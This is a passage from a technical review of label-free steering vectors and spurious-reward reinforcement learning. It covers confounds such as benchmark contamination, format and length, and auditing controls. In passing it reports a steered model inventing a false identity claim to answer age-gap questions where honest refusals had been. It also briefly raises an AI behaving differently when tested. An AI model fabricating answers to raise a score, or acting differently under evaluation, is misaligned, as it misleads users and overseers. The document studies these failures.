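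In that test, they applied the finished vectors to 4,500 other problems from MATH, the source of MATH-500. Accuracy rose by 24.6 points to 70.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, and by 22.9 points to 75.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These gains are large and show that the vectors help with more than the 500 training questions. But the new problems resemble the old ones in subject, style and answer format, and presumably in how often the majority is right, so the test doesn't show whether the vectors would help with other kinds of question.

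Vakada and colleagues also reproduced an earlier method that trains vectors on 40,000 other problems with known answers. In a matched test on MATH-500, the original model scored 46.8%, the label-free vectors 72.0% and the labelled vectors 75.6%. The two sets of vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.17, yet both corrected the same 129 problems that the original model got wrong. The labelled vectors corrected another 26 and the label-free vectors another 17. If the corrections were independent, they would have overlapped on about 85 problems, but some extra overlap is expected because easier problems are easier for both.

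Vectors trained with and without labels point in quite different directions but fix mostly the same mistakes. In the later layers, the label-free vectors were closest to tokens such as "solve", "Therefore" and "boxed", the command that marks a final answer. This fits the idea that the vectors mainly encourage a complete solution in the expected format, though Vakada and colleagues don't take it as proof of what the vectors compute.

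### What the audit found

Vakada and colleagues trained vectors for four more benchmarks, three with images and one with audio, and then checked whether something other than better reasoning had caused the gains.

On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, accuracy rose by 4.7 points. Part of the gain came from format, because the official program failed far less often to extract an answer after training. On LogicVista, a visual reasoning test of 448 problems, steering corrected 77 wrong answers and made 47 right ones wrong, and the audit found no dominant confound. This is the best evidence in the set that the method can improve the answers themselves.

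MathVista's 49 age-gap questions ask how far apart in age two people in a photograph are. The steered model's constant answer of 0 was right once. It reached that answer by claiming that the two people were the same person, but Vakada and colleagues checked the photograph and found this false. The unsteered model got none of the 49 right, mostly because it replied that the age gap could not be determined. The labelled score therefore rose by one question although the answers had become worse, with a made-up number replacing mostly honest refusals. The effect on the headline result is small, since this was one of the 62 questions gained in the audited run.

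The audio result has a bigger problem, because most of the gain came from a single question template. In MMAU, 153 of the 1,000 questions use this template, which asks how many words in a recording contain a stressed or unstressed phoneme. Accuracy on these rose from 40.5% to 55.6%, which accounts for 23 of the 35 questions gained. On the other 847 it rose by only 1.4 points, within the variation between seeds. Neither model's stated reasoning led to its answers on the template. Vakada and colleagues suspect that the steered model learned to give smaller numbers, which happen to be right more often in this dataset. They say they don't claim an improvement on the rest of MMAU.

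A user without labels could have noticed the 49 zeros by reading the outputs. The phoneme shortcut would have been much harder to find, because its only clear sign was a gain in accuracy on one template. The reward would not have exposed either problem. If every sampled response is 0, every response matches the majority and gets the full reward.

### Gains from random and incorrect rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic doubt about results on Qwen models and MATH-500. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. The table shows the gain they reported on MATH-500 for each reward, in percentage points.

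| Reward | Gain |
|---|---|
| True answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Format only | 13.8 |

A random reward shouldn't teach anything. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describe the usual theory. If a reward accepts a fraction $\rho^+$ of wrong responses and rejects a fraction $\rho^-$ of correct ones, and its errors are otherwise random, the useful signal is proportional to

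$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

For a coin toss, $J = 1 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$.

Shao and colleagues trace the gain to a detail of the training algorithm, GRPO. To keep each update small, GRPO stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once the new probability exceeds the old one by a set factor, such as 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.5 reaches this limit at 0.6, but for a token at 0.85 the limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. The limit therefore restrains only less likely tokens, so even random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, often writes a solution as program code without running it, which in this model is associated with better answers. The frequency of such solutions rose from 65% to over 90%. The same rewards often brought no gain for Llama3 or OLMo2.

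In Shao and colleagues' experiment, training on the majority vote produced a 27.1-point gain, only 5.7 points more than training on a coin toss. Most of the gain may therefore not depend on the majority being right. Someone who compared the trained model only with the untrained one would credit the whole gain to the vote.

It is uncertain how far this applies to the bias vectors. Vakada and colleagues used the same model and a similar majority-vote reward, and their gain of 23.5 points is close to the 21.4 from random rewards. But their comparisons include no random reward, and their printed algorithm has no clipping step. Random rewards might therefore produce a smaller gain with their vectors than with Shao and colleagues' models.

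### Contaminated questions and low starting scores

Another explanation, from Wu and colleagues, is that Qwen's training data probably included MATH-500 problems and solutions. They gave each model the first 60% of a MATH-500 question and asked it to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, Qwen2.5-7B in 21.2% and Llama3.1-8B in 3.8%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the incomplete questions correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, none of the three models completed any of the questions.

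Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps to test whether spurious rewards work on unseen questions. True rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards brought small and unstable gains at best, and rewards for wrong answers made performance collapse. They conclude that spurious rewards help Qwen retrieve memorised answers.

Their evidence of contamination is strong, but the arithmetic experiment can't fully isolate its effect. Long calculations differ from competition problems in more than novelty. They involve little choice of method, and the reward was graded by closeness to the answer instead of being simply right or wrong. A habit that helps with word problems might not help with long calculations, even if the model had memorised nothing.

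Contamination is particularly damaging for claims about label-free methods. If a model was trained on the published solutions, the benchmark's labels are already in its weights, and a majority vote can recover them. Suppose the model has memorised 20% of the questions, and the majority is right on all of these and on 65% of the rest. The majority is then right on 72% of the benchmark but only 65% of new questions of the same difficulty. Memorisation can't help on a task that nobody has solved, because there are no published answers. The 4,500 transfer problems don't remove the concern about contamination, because they come from the same public collection.

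A low starting score can also exaggerate a gain. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.0% on MATH-500 with the official chat template, which formats the question as a conversation, and 67.6% without it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% with the template and 72.2% without it. Measured from the scores without the template, Vakada and colleagues' gains would shrink from 30.8 to 9.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 7.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The comparison is rough because the two studies may differ in their prompts and grading, but it suggests that a better prompt could produce much of the improvement that the vectors do.

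Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than official or standardised evaluations did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when evaluated correctly.

### Later replies

Contamination probably isn't the whole explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that random rewards can also improve Llama and QwQ models. They tested mainly on MATH-500, which Llama3.1-8B shows little sign of having memorised. They also dispute that clipping explains the gains. By their analysis, clipping makes a model more certain of its answers but gives no useful learning signal of its own, and greater certainty alone doesn't guarantee better performance. The paper also discusses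 an objection by Oertell and colleagues, who attribute the reported gains to quirks of the algorithms and evaluations. In their experiments, random rewards didn't reliably help and sometimes did harm.

*Spurious Rewards* has changed little in response. The February 2026 revision still reports a 21.4-point gain from random rewards and attributes it to clipping, but it states explicitly that such gains don't reflect genuine improvements in capability.

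Incorrect rewards also look more harmful in other experiments. In one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, training on a model's own wrong answers left it 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, and the damage increased with the share of wrong labels. This need not contradict Shao and colleagues, whose model also did 5 points worse with incorrect rewards than with true ones. In the surveyed study, 16.4% of the answers labelled wrong were actually correct, because the reference answers were incomplete or the checking program had missed an equivalent form.

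The most recent experiment, described in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), trained an OLMo-2 model with coin-toss rewards on prompts made of random tokens. Some prompts also included an instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. After 500 steps, accuracy differed sharply with and without the instruction in the training prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The proposed explanation is that the instruction draws out behaviour the model can already produce, and random updates sometimes make that behaviour easier to use. Since the instruction also specifies an answer format, some of the effect could be due to format alone.

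Researchers still disagree about how much of the effect comes from memory, format, clipping or latent ability. But a coin toss contains no information about the right answer, so any benefit must come from what the model already tends to do. Qwen's existing tendencies happen to help on MATH-500. The same training could just as easily strengthen tendencies that hurt performance on another task, and a user without labels would have no score with which to detect the harm.

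## Controls and small labelled audits

Several tests that need no labels can catch some of these failures, but passing them doesn't show that a direction is right. A small set of trusted labels can add a lot if the designer uses them on questions where the correct answer differs from the one the suspected confound would predict.

### Random directions and shuffled sides

The simplest control replaces the direction with a random vector of the same length and repeats the evaluation. If the random vector does as well, the original result is no evidence that the direction represents anything. This control is easy to pass. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that the activations of Llama-3.1-8B vary mainly along about 60 of 4,096 dimensions, and a random vector has on average only 1.5% of its squared length in those 60. A vector computed from real activations could therefore beat it without representing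 the intended property.

Shuffling the sides is a stricter control. For each pair, the designer randomly chooses which response counts as the better one, then recomputes the direction. The shuffled vectors come from the same texts, so they lie where activations vary. By chance alone, the real direction would beat all of 99 shuffled ones one time in a hundred. But shuffling removes confounds along with the intended property, so the test shows only that the two sides differ systematically in some way.

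Rescaling a shuffled vector to the length of the real one amplifies any chance imbalance between the sides. For example, with 100 pairs whose differences each have length 10, a shuffled average has a length of about 1. If the real vector has length 5, rescaling makes the shuffled one five times longer. The designer should therefore report results with and without rescaling.

Swapping which response in a pair counts as the better one is useless as a control for singular value decomposition (SVD), because SVD returns the same directions either way. A better control for AlignEZ would contrast two responses sampled under the same persona, because they should not differ systematically in helpfulness.

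Farquhar and colleagues compared each unsupervised method with a floor and a ceiling. The floor was a probe with random parameters, and the ceiling was a probe trained on correct answers. The trained probe needs labels, but it helps explain why an unsupervised method fails. If the trained probe's accuracy is also low, a linear probe may be unable to read the property from those activations. If its accuracy is high, the activations contained the information and the unsupervised method picked out something else.

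### Matched and paraphrased pairs

To test whether length contributes to the direction, the designer keeps only pairs whose responses have nearly equal lengths and rebuilds the direction. In the earlier example, the sides differed by 1.0 unit of honesty, 1.5 of style and 2.0 of length, so matching would change the vector from $(1.0, 1.5, 2.0)$ to $(1.0, 1.5, 0)$. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.67, which shows, without any truth labels, that length contributed heavily to the original direction. Matching on length raises the cosine with honesty from 0.37 to 0.55, but the new direction is still mostly style.

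To control for style, a separate model can paraphrase both responses in the same plain register. Any habits of its own appear in both and cancel. If rewriting reduced the style gap from 1.5 to 0.3, the direction's cosine with honesty would rise to 0.96. If the original direction's effect on the intended property disappears after matching or rewriting, that is evidence against the direction. However, paraphrasing can also remove part of that property. Hedges such as "I'm not certain" are partly style, but they also help make an answer honest.

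The designer has to compare the effects of the old and new vectors as well as the angle between them, because a low cosine is not conclusive by itself. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The cosines between vectors from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors steered about equally well on average.

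Matching also discards data, so the matched vector should be compared with one built from a random subset of the same size. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) ranked labelled examples by how likely each was to have been in the model's training data, then built steering vectors from the top of the ranking. On Tülu-3-8B, whose fine-tuning data is public, these vectors beat those from the bottom of the ranking but were only competitive with those from random subsets of equal size. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random selection did better than the top of the ranking. Comparing only the top and bottom of the ranking on Tülu would have made the selection rule look more useful than it was. The same control would suit any rule that discards pairs, including AlignEZ's filter, which removes pairs that are too similar.

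### Planted features and other sanity checks

Farquhar and colleagues offer their experiments with planted words and opinions as sanity checks for future methods. The designer decides which texts get the planted feature, so scoring a probe against it requires no knowledge of the truth, and a high score counts against the method.

The check also works on the sorting step. Suppose the designer adds a confident closing sentence to one randomly chosen response in each pair, and the model then ranks the two responses. If the sentence had no influence, the response containing it would rank higher about half the time. With 400 pairs, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a rate of 60% would be clear evidence that confident wording affects the labels.

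A very prominent planted feature might mislead any unsupervised method, and a faint one might mislead none, so a fair test varies the feature's strength and reports where the method begins to fail. Passing shows only that the method resists the features the designer thought to plant, which may not include those that matter in real data.

Accuracy can also hide a problem. When Alice's prompt implied wrong answers about companies, Farquhar and colleagues set the sign of each probe using only the other topics, so that they could still detect a reversal on companies. The principal-component method stayed accurate on companies, but a plot of the activations showed four clusters, separated by the correct topic and by Alice's opinion. A small change in the data might have made the method track her opinion instead.

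A further check is to replace the prompt template with a different reasonable one. If the answers change a lot, the result depends partly on an arbitrary choice of template. Stable answers are weaker evidence that the result is sound, because a confound can affect the answers under every template.

The last of these checks compares a method with a simpler one that lacks its supposed advantage. Farquhar and colleagues found that contrast-consistent search (CCS) and the principal-component method, which ignores logical consistency, agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. They infer that the consistency condition contributes little. This evidence is suggestive at best, because two good truth detectors would also share errors on hard questions. An analysis by Emmons, which they cite, provides stronger support. It found the principal-component method 97–98% as effective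 as CCS in the original experiments.

### Tasks where the confound reverses

A confound that helps on one task may hurt on another. For example, long answers tend to be preferred on general instructions but tend to be wrong on factual questions. A designer can therefore build a direction for "better" on general instructions and test it on factual questions. If the direction mainly encodes length, it should score below 50%. Such a score is more informative than one near chance because it shows that the direction encodes something consistent but wrong. The cross-rule test that exposed the vector for the word "contradiction" worked this way.

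The test needs known answers, which a program can supply for simple material such as arithmetic problems. For half of the problems, the program can pair a short correct solution with a long incorrect one, and for the other half, a long correct solution with a short incorrect one. A direction that tracks truth should do well on both halves, while one that tracks length should do well on only one.

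Good transfer rules out only confounds that reverse between the tasks. Poor transfer is also ambiguous, because a model may represent correctness differently in arithmetic and in factual recall. A score far below chance fits that explanation less well than a score near chance does.

### Projecting out a confound

Once a test has identified a confound, the designer can try to remove it. If $c$ is the confound's direction, scaled to length one, then

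$$v' = v - (v \cdot c)\,c$$

has no component along $c$. Moving an activation along $c$ no longer changes the reading of a probe that uses $v'$.

Projection also removes whatever part of the intended property lies along $c$. Suppose the truth direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the length direction is $(1, 0)$. Removing length from truth leaves $(0, 0.8)$, whose cosine with the original truth direction is 0.8. In general, the remaining cosine is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the cosine between the intended direction and $c$. It is 0.95 when $\rho = 0.3$, but only 0.44 when $\rho = 0.9$.

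The designer starts from a vector that mixes truth with other features. Suppose truth lies along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and length along $(1, 0)$. If the better responses have one more unit of truth and two more of length, the difference of means is $(0.6, 0.8) + (2, 0) = (2.6, 0.8)$. Its cosine with truth is 0.81, and projecting out length leaves a vector whose cosine is 0.80, so projection gains nothing by that measure. But under the mixed vector, an extra unit of length raises a response's score by 2.6, while an extra unit of truth raises it by only 2.2. After projection, length has no effect and a unit of truth raises the score by 0.64. When features overlap, a high cosine with truth does not guarantee a good probe.

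Steering with the projected vector might also shorten responses, depending on how later layers use the activation. Since $(0, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8) - 0.6 \times (1, 0)$, adding the projected vector is the same as adding one unit of the truth direction and subtracting 0.6 units of the length direction.

All of this assumes that the designer knows $c$. A program can measure length, so finding the length direction takes no truth labels. But a contrast between a model's long and short answers may also capture truth if the long ones are more often correct. It is safer to use texts in which truth doesn't vary, such as the same correct answer with and without padding. The designer should then train a new probe to predict length from the projected activations. If the probe succeeds, the removal was incomplete because other directions still carry length.

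### Separating a vector into components

Hiramatsu and colleagues developed a method that looks for components nobody has named in advance. It has four steps:

1. It records the activation at every response token in a positive and a negative dataset, then pairs each positive activation with the most similar negative one in its batch and subtracts. The pairing is meant to cancel what the tokens themselves contribute and leave the difference in context.
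2. It trains a sparse autoencoder on these differences. The autoencoder has only 16 features, of which about four are active at a time, and it approximates each difference as a sum of their directions with no negative weights.
3. It steers the model with each of the 16 directions, and a language model describes how the responses changed.
4. Language-model judges keep the directions that seem relevant to the positive dataset, match their descriptions, and don't duplicate one another.

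One medical vector came from contrasting answers about biomedical research with answers to general instructions. Its components in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B concerned cell signalling, treatments, research findings and diseases. One component in Llama-3.1-8B reflected only frequent use of the word "patients".

Hiramatsu and colleagues measured each direction's consistency by having a judge name the main concept that steering introduced in each of 128 responses, then averaging the similarity between these concepts. The components were on average more consistent than the undivided vector in seven of eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. In one Llama layer, for example, the medical components averaged 0.41, compared with 0.14 for the undivided vector. In the eighth combination, the undivided "unsafe" vector was already narrow and mostly produced text about cyberattacks.

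Hiramatsu and colleagues applied the same filter to randomly chosen single differences and found that it accounted for part of this gain, though the autoencoder still did better in most settings.

The fourth step can discard evidence of confounds, because a component for length or tone might look irrelevant to the dataset. An auditor should therefore read the rejected descriptions as well. Consistency doesn't show that a component is the intended one, since a pure length vector would also be very consistent. And because language models describe, judge and select the components, the method would miss any confound that those models all overlook. Once the auditor has picked a component to remove, the method uses the projection formula above, which has the same drawback where the component overlaps with the intended property.

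### Agreement among the differences

One label-free number does help to predict whether steering will work. If $d_i$ is the activation difference for pair $i$ and $v$ is their mean, agreement is the average cosine

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(d_i, v).$$

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a 2025 master's thesis released as a preprint in 2026, measured $A$ for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each vector was built from 250 pairs and tested on 500 other questions. Behaviours with higher agreement showed larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering made the intended answer less likely. This happened on about a third of all test questions, and on 3% to 50% of those for individual behaviours.

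Low agreement is therefore a useful warning, but high agreement doesn't show which property the vector steers. $A$ depends only on the activations, so it would be the same whatever name the designer gave the property. The thesis could connect agreement with the target behaviours only because its datasets specified which answer showed each behaviour.

A confound can even raise agreement, so choosing the contrast with the higher agreement can give a worse direction. Suppose every pair differs by one unit of honesty, plus a perpendicular difference of length 2 that varies randomly between pairs. With many pairs, $A$ is about $1/\sqrt{1+4} = 0.45$, and the mean points along honesty. If a confound then adds the same vector of length 2 to every difference, perpendicular to the other components, agreement rises to $\sqrt{5}/\sqrt{5+4} = 0.75$, but the mean's cosine with honesty falls from 1 to 0.45.

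The thesis contains evidence of a similar effect. Adding instructions or worked examples to the prompt to encourage or discourage the behaviour raised agreement. With some of these prompts, ten pairs gave nearly the same vector as the full set, with a cosine above 0.95 for most behaviours. But no type of prompt clearly steered better than the others. Agreement probably rose because the same instructions appear in every pair and add a shared difference. Persona contrasts also repeat instructions across pairs, so high agreement among them is especially weak evidence.

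### A small labelled audit

Labels can show whether a direction gives correct answers, which agreement can't, but a random sample uses them inefficiently. If a direction is right on 70% of 100 labelled questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/100} \approx 0.046$, so the 95% margin is about 9 percentage points either way. Labelling more random questions would narrow the margin but wouldn't show why the direction is right 70% of the time.

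Suppose the rival explanation is that the direction follows the model's majority answer, which is wrong on 30% of questions. Labelling 67 questions should yield about 20 with a wrong majority. For each question, the auditor scores one correct and one incorrect response along the direction, using the majority answer as the incorrect response whenever it is wrong. The table shows how many questions each of two directions should get right.

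| Direction | Majority right (47) | Majority wrong (20) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows agreement only | 47 | 0 | 70% |
| Follows truth with 70% accuracy throughout | 33 | 14 | 70% |

The two directions have identical overall scores, but the 20 questions with a wrong majority separate them completely. Five such questions would usually be enough to reject pure agreement, because a direction that is right on 70% of such questions would get all five wrong only 0.2% of the time. Showing that a direction does better than chance takes more questions. With 20, chance alone would produce 15 or more correct answers about 2% of the time, while a direction with 80% accuracy on these questions would reach 15 in about four out of five audits.

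The number of labels needed depends on how often the majority answer is wrong. If it is wrong on 10% of questions, the auditor would need to label about 200 questions to find 20 errors. Labelling only questions on which the model's samples disagree would find errors faster, but would miss the confident errors that matter most, so the audit should also include questions with high agreement. On some of those, none of the samples will be correct, and someone will have to supply a correct solution. If a person writes it, it will differ from the model's text in style as well as correctness.

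The same design works for other confounds. To test for length, the auditor would collect questions on which the correct response is the shorter one. Passing an audit rules out only the confound it was built to test.

An audit also loses its value if the designer keeps trying directions until one passes. If the designer tests ten useless directions on the same 20 questions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one direction gives at least 15 correct answers is about 19%. Any direction that passes after repeated attempts needs to be tested again on new questions.

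### Building the direction from labelled errors

A designer with some labels could use them to build the direction instead. Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, run a model on multiple-choice questions with known answers and build the contrast from its results. One variant uses only the questions the model got wrong, pairing each with the correct answer on the positive side and the model's answer on the negative side.

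This reverses the agreement confound. With $t$ for correctness and $m$ for agreement, as before, the contrast is

$$(t - m) - (-t + m) = 2t - 2m,$$

so the vector steers towards correct answers and away from the model's usual ones. A second variant contrasts the model's chosen answers on questions it got right with those on questions it got wrong. That gives $(t+m) - (-t+m) = 2t$, which cancels agreement, but the two sides now contain different questions and may differ in topic or difficulty.

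Across three models, Cui and Chen report gains of 10.1% on tests of social bias, 5.2% on moral judgement, and 34.8% on truthfulness and sycophancy. They found no reliable gain on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, although one model improved on all three. A fixed vector at one layer was therefore not a dependable way to improve knowledge, even though its construction used correct answers.

Known answers do not remove other confounds either. In many of the bias questions, the correct answer is that the text doesn't say. If a model's errors consist mostly of naming a person anyway, the vector may simply favour "can't be determined". The gains persisted when the model answered without being given options, but a preference for that answer could also persist. A third variant contains no chosen answers and contrasts questions the model got right with those it got wrong. It did best on moral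 judgement, which is hard to explain if the benefit comes from a direction for correct answers.

The method also uses labels to choose the layer and strength. Cui and Chen searched layers 8 to 25 and strengths from 0.25 to 32 on a labelled validation set. The chosen strengths were sometimes harmful elsewhere. For example, sycophancy vectors lowered MMLU accuracy by 21 points on average. For general use, they recommend the middle third of the layers and a strength of about 1. A designer without labels could adopt these defaults, but they come from labelled tests on other tasks.

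The number of labels can be small. Cui and Chen varied the training set from 12 to 2,400 questions and found that accuracy rose only moderately with more data. If a designer can collect 67 labels for an audit, the label-free direction should do better than a direction built from a similar number of labels, with both tested on questions not used to build either. Otherwise, building the direction without labels has little benefit.

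Using a few labels also changes what the designer can claim. "Built without labels and checked on 67 questions" is accurate only if the audit played no part in choosing the sign, layer or strength. Choosing the sign can take very few labels if the direction is accurate enough. Nine labels would identify the correct sign 98% of the time for a direction that is 80% accurate, but only 73% of the time for one that is 60% accurate.

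### When no trusted label exists

On some tasks, nobody can supply even 20 reliable answers. Shuffled sides, matched lengths, planted features and changes of prompt still work as controls, because they don't need correct answers. Contradictions also put an upper limit on accuracy. If a direction rates both statements as true in 20% of contradictory pairs, at least one rating in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 10% of all the ratings are wrong. A low rate of contradictions doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, especially for CCS, which is trained for consistency.

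Some labels only become available later, so a designer can record a direction's ratings of forecasts and score them after the events have happened. Easy tasks with known answers can also substitute for labels on the target task, although the combinations that Canavan and colleagues tested did not reliably overcome competing features. Both substitutes require the direction to behave similarly on the target task. Canavan and colleagues also set aside the possibility that an AI system might intentionally interfere with the methods. Such a system could behave differently in a test.

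The hardest spurious feature to rule out is one that represents someone else's beliefs. Representing what different political groups, cultures or famous people think would help a model predict human text, so it may learn to do this. Farquhar and colleagues point out that such beliefs can satisfy the same consistency conditions as knowledge, so adding more conditions may not single out what the model itself knows. Burns has argued that there will be few truth-like features of this kind, few enough to list them and identify the right one, but Farquhar and colleagues expect many. Even with a short list, identifying the right feature would require at least one question with a known answer on which the candidates disagree.
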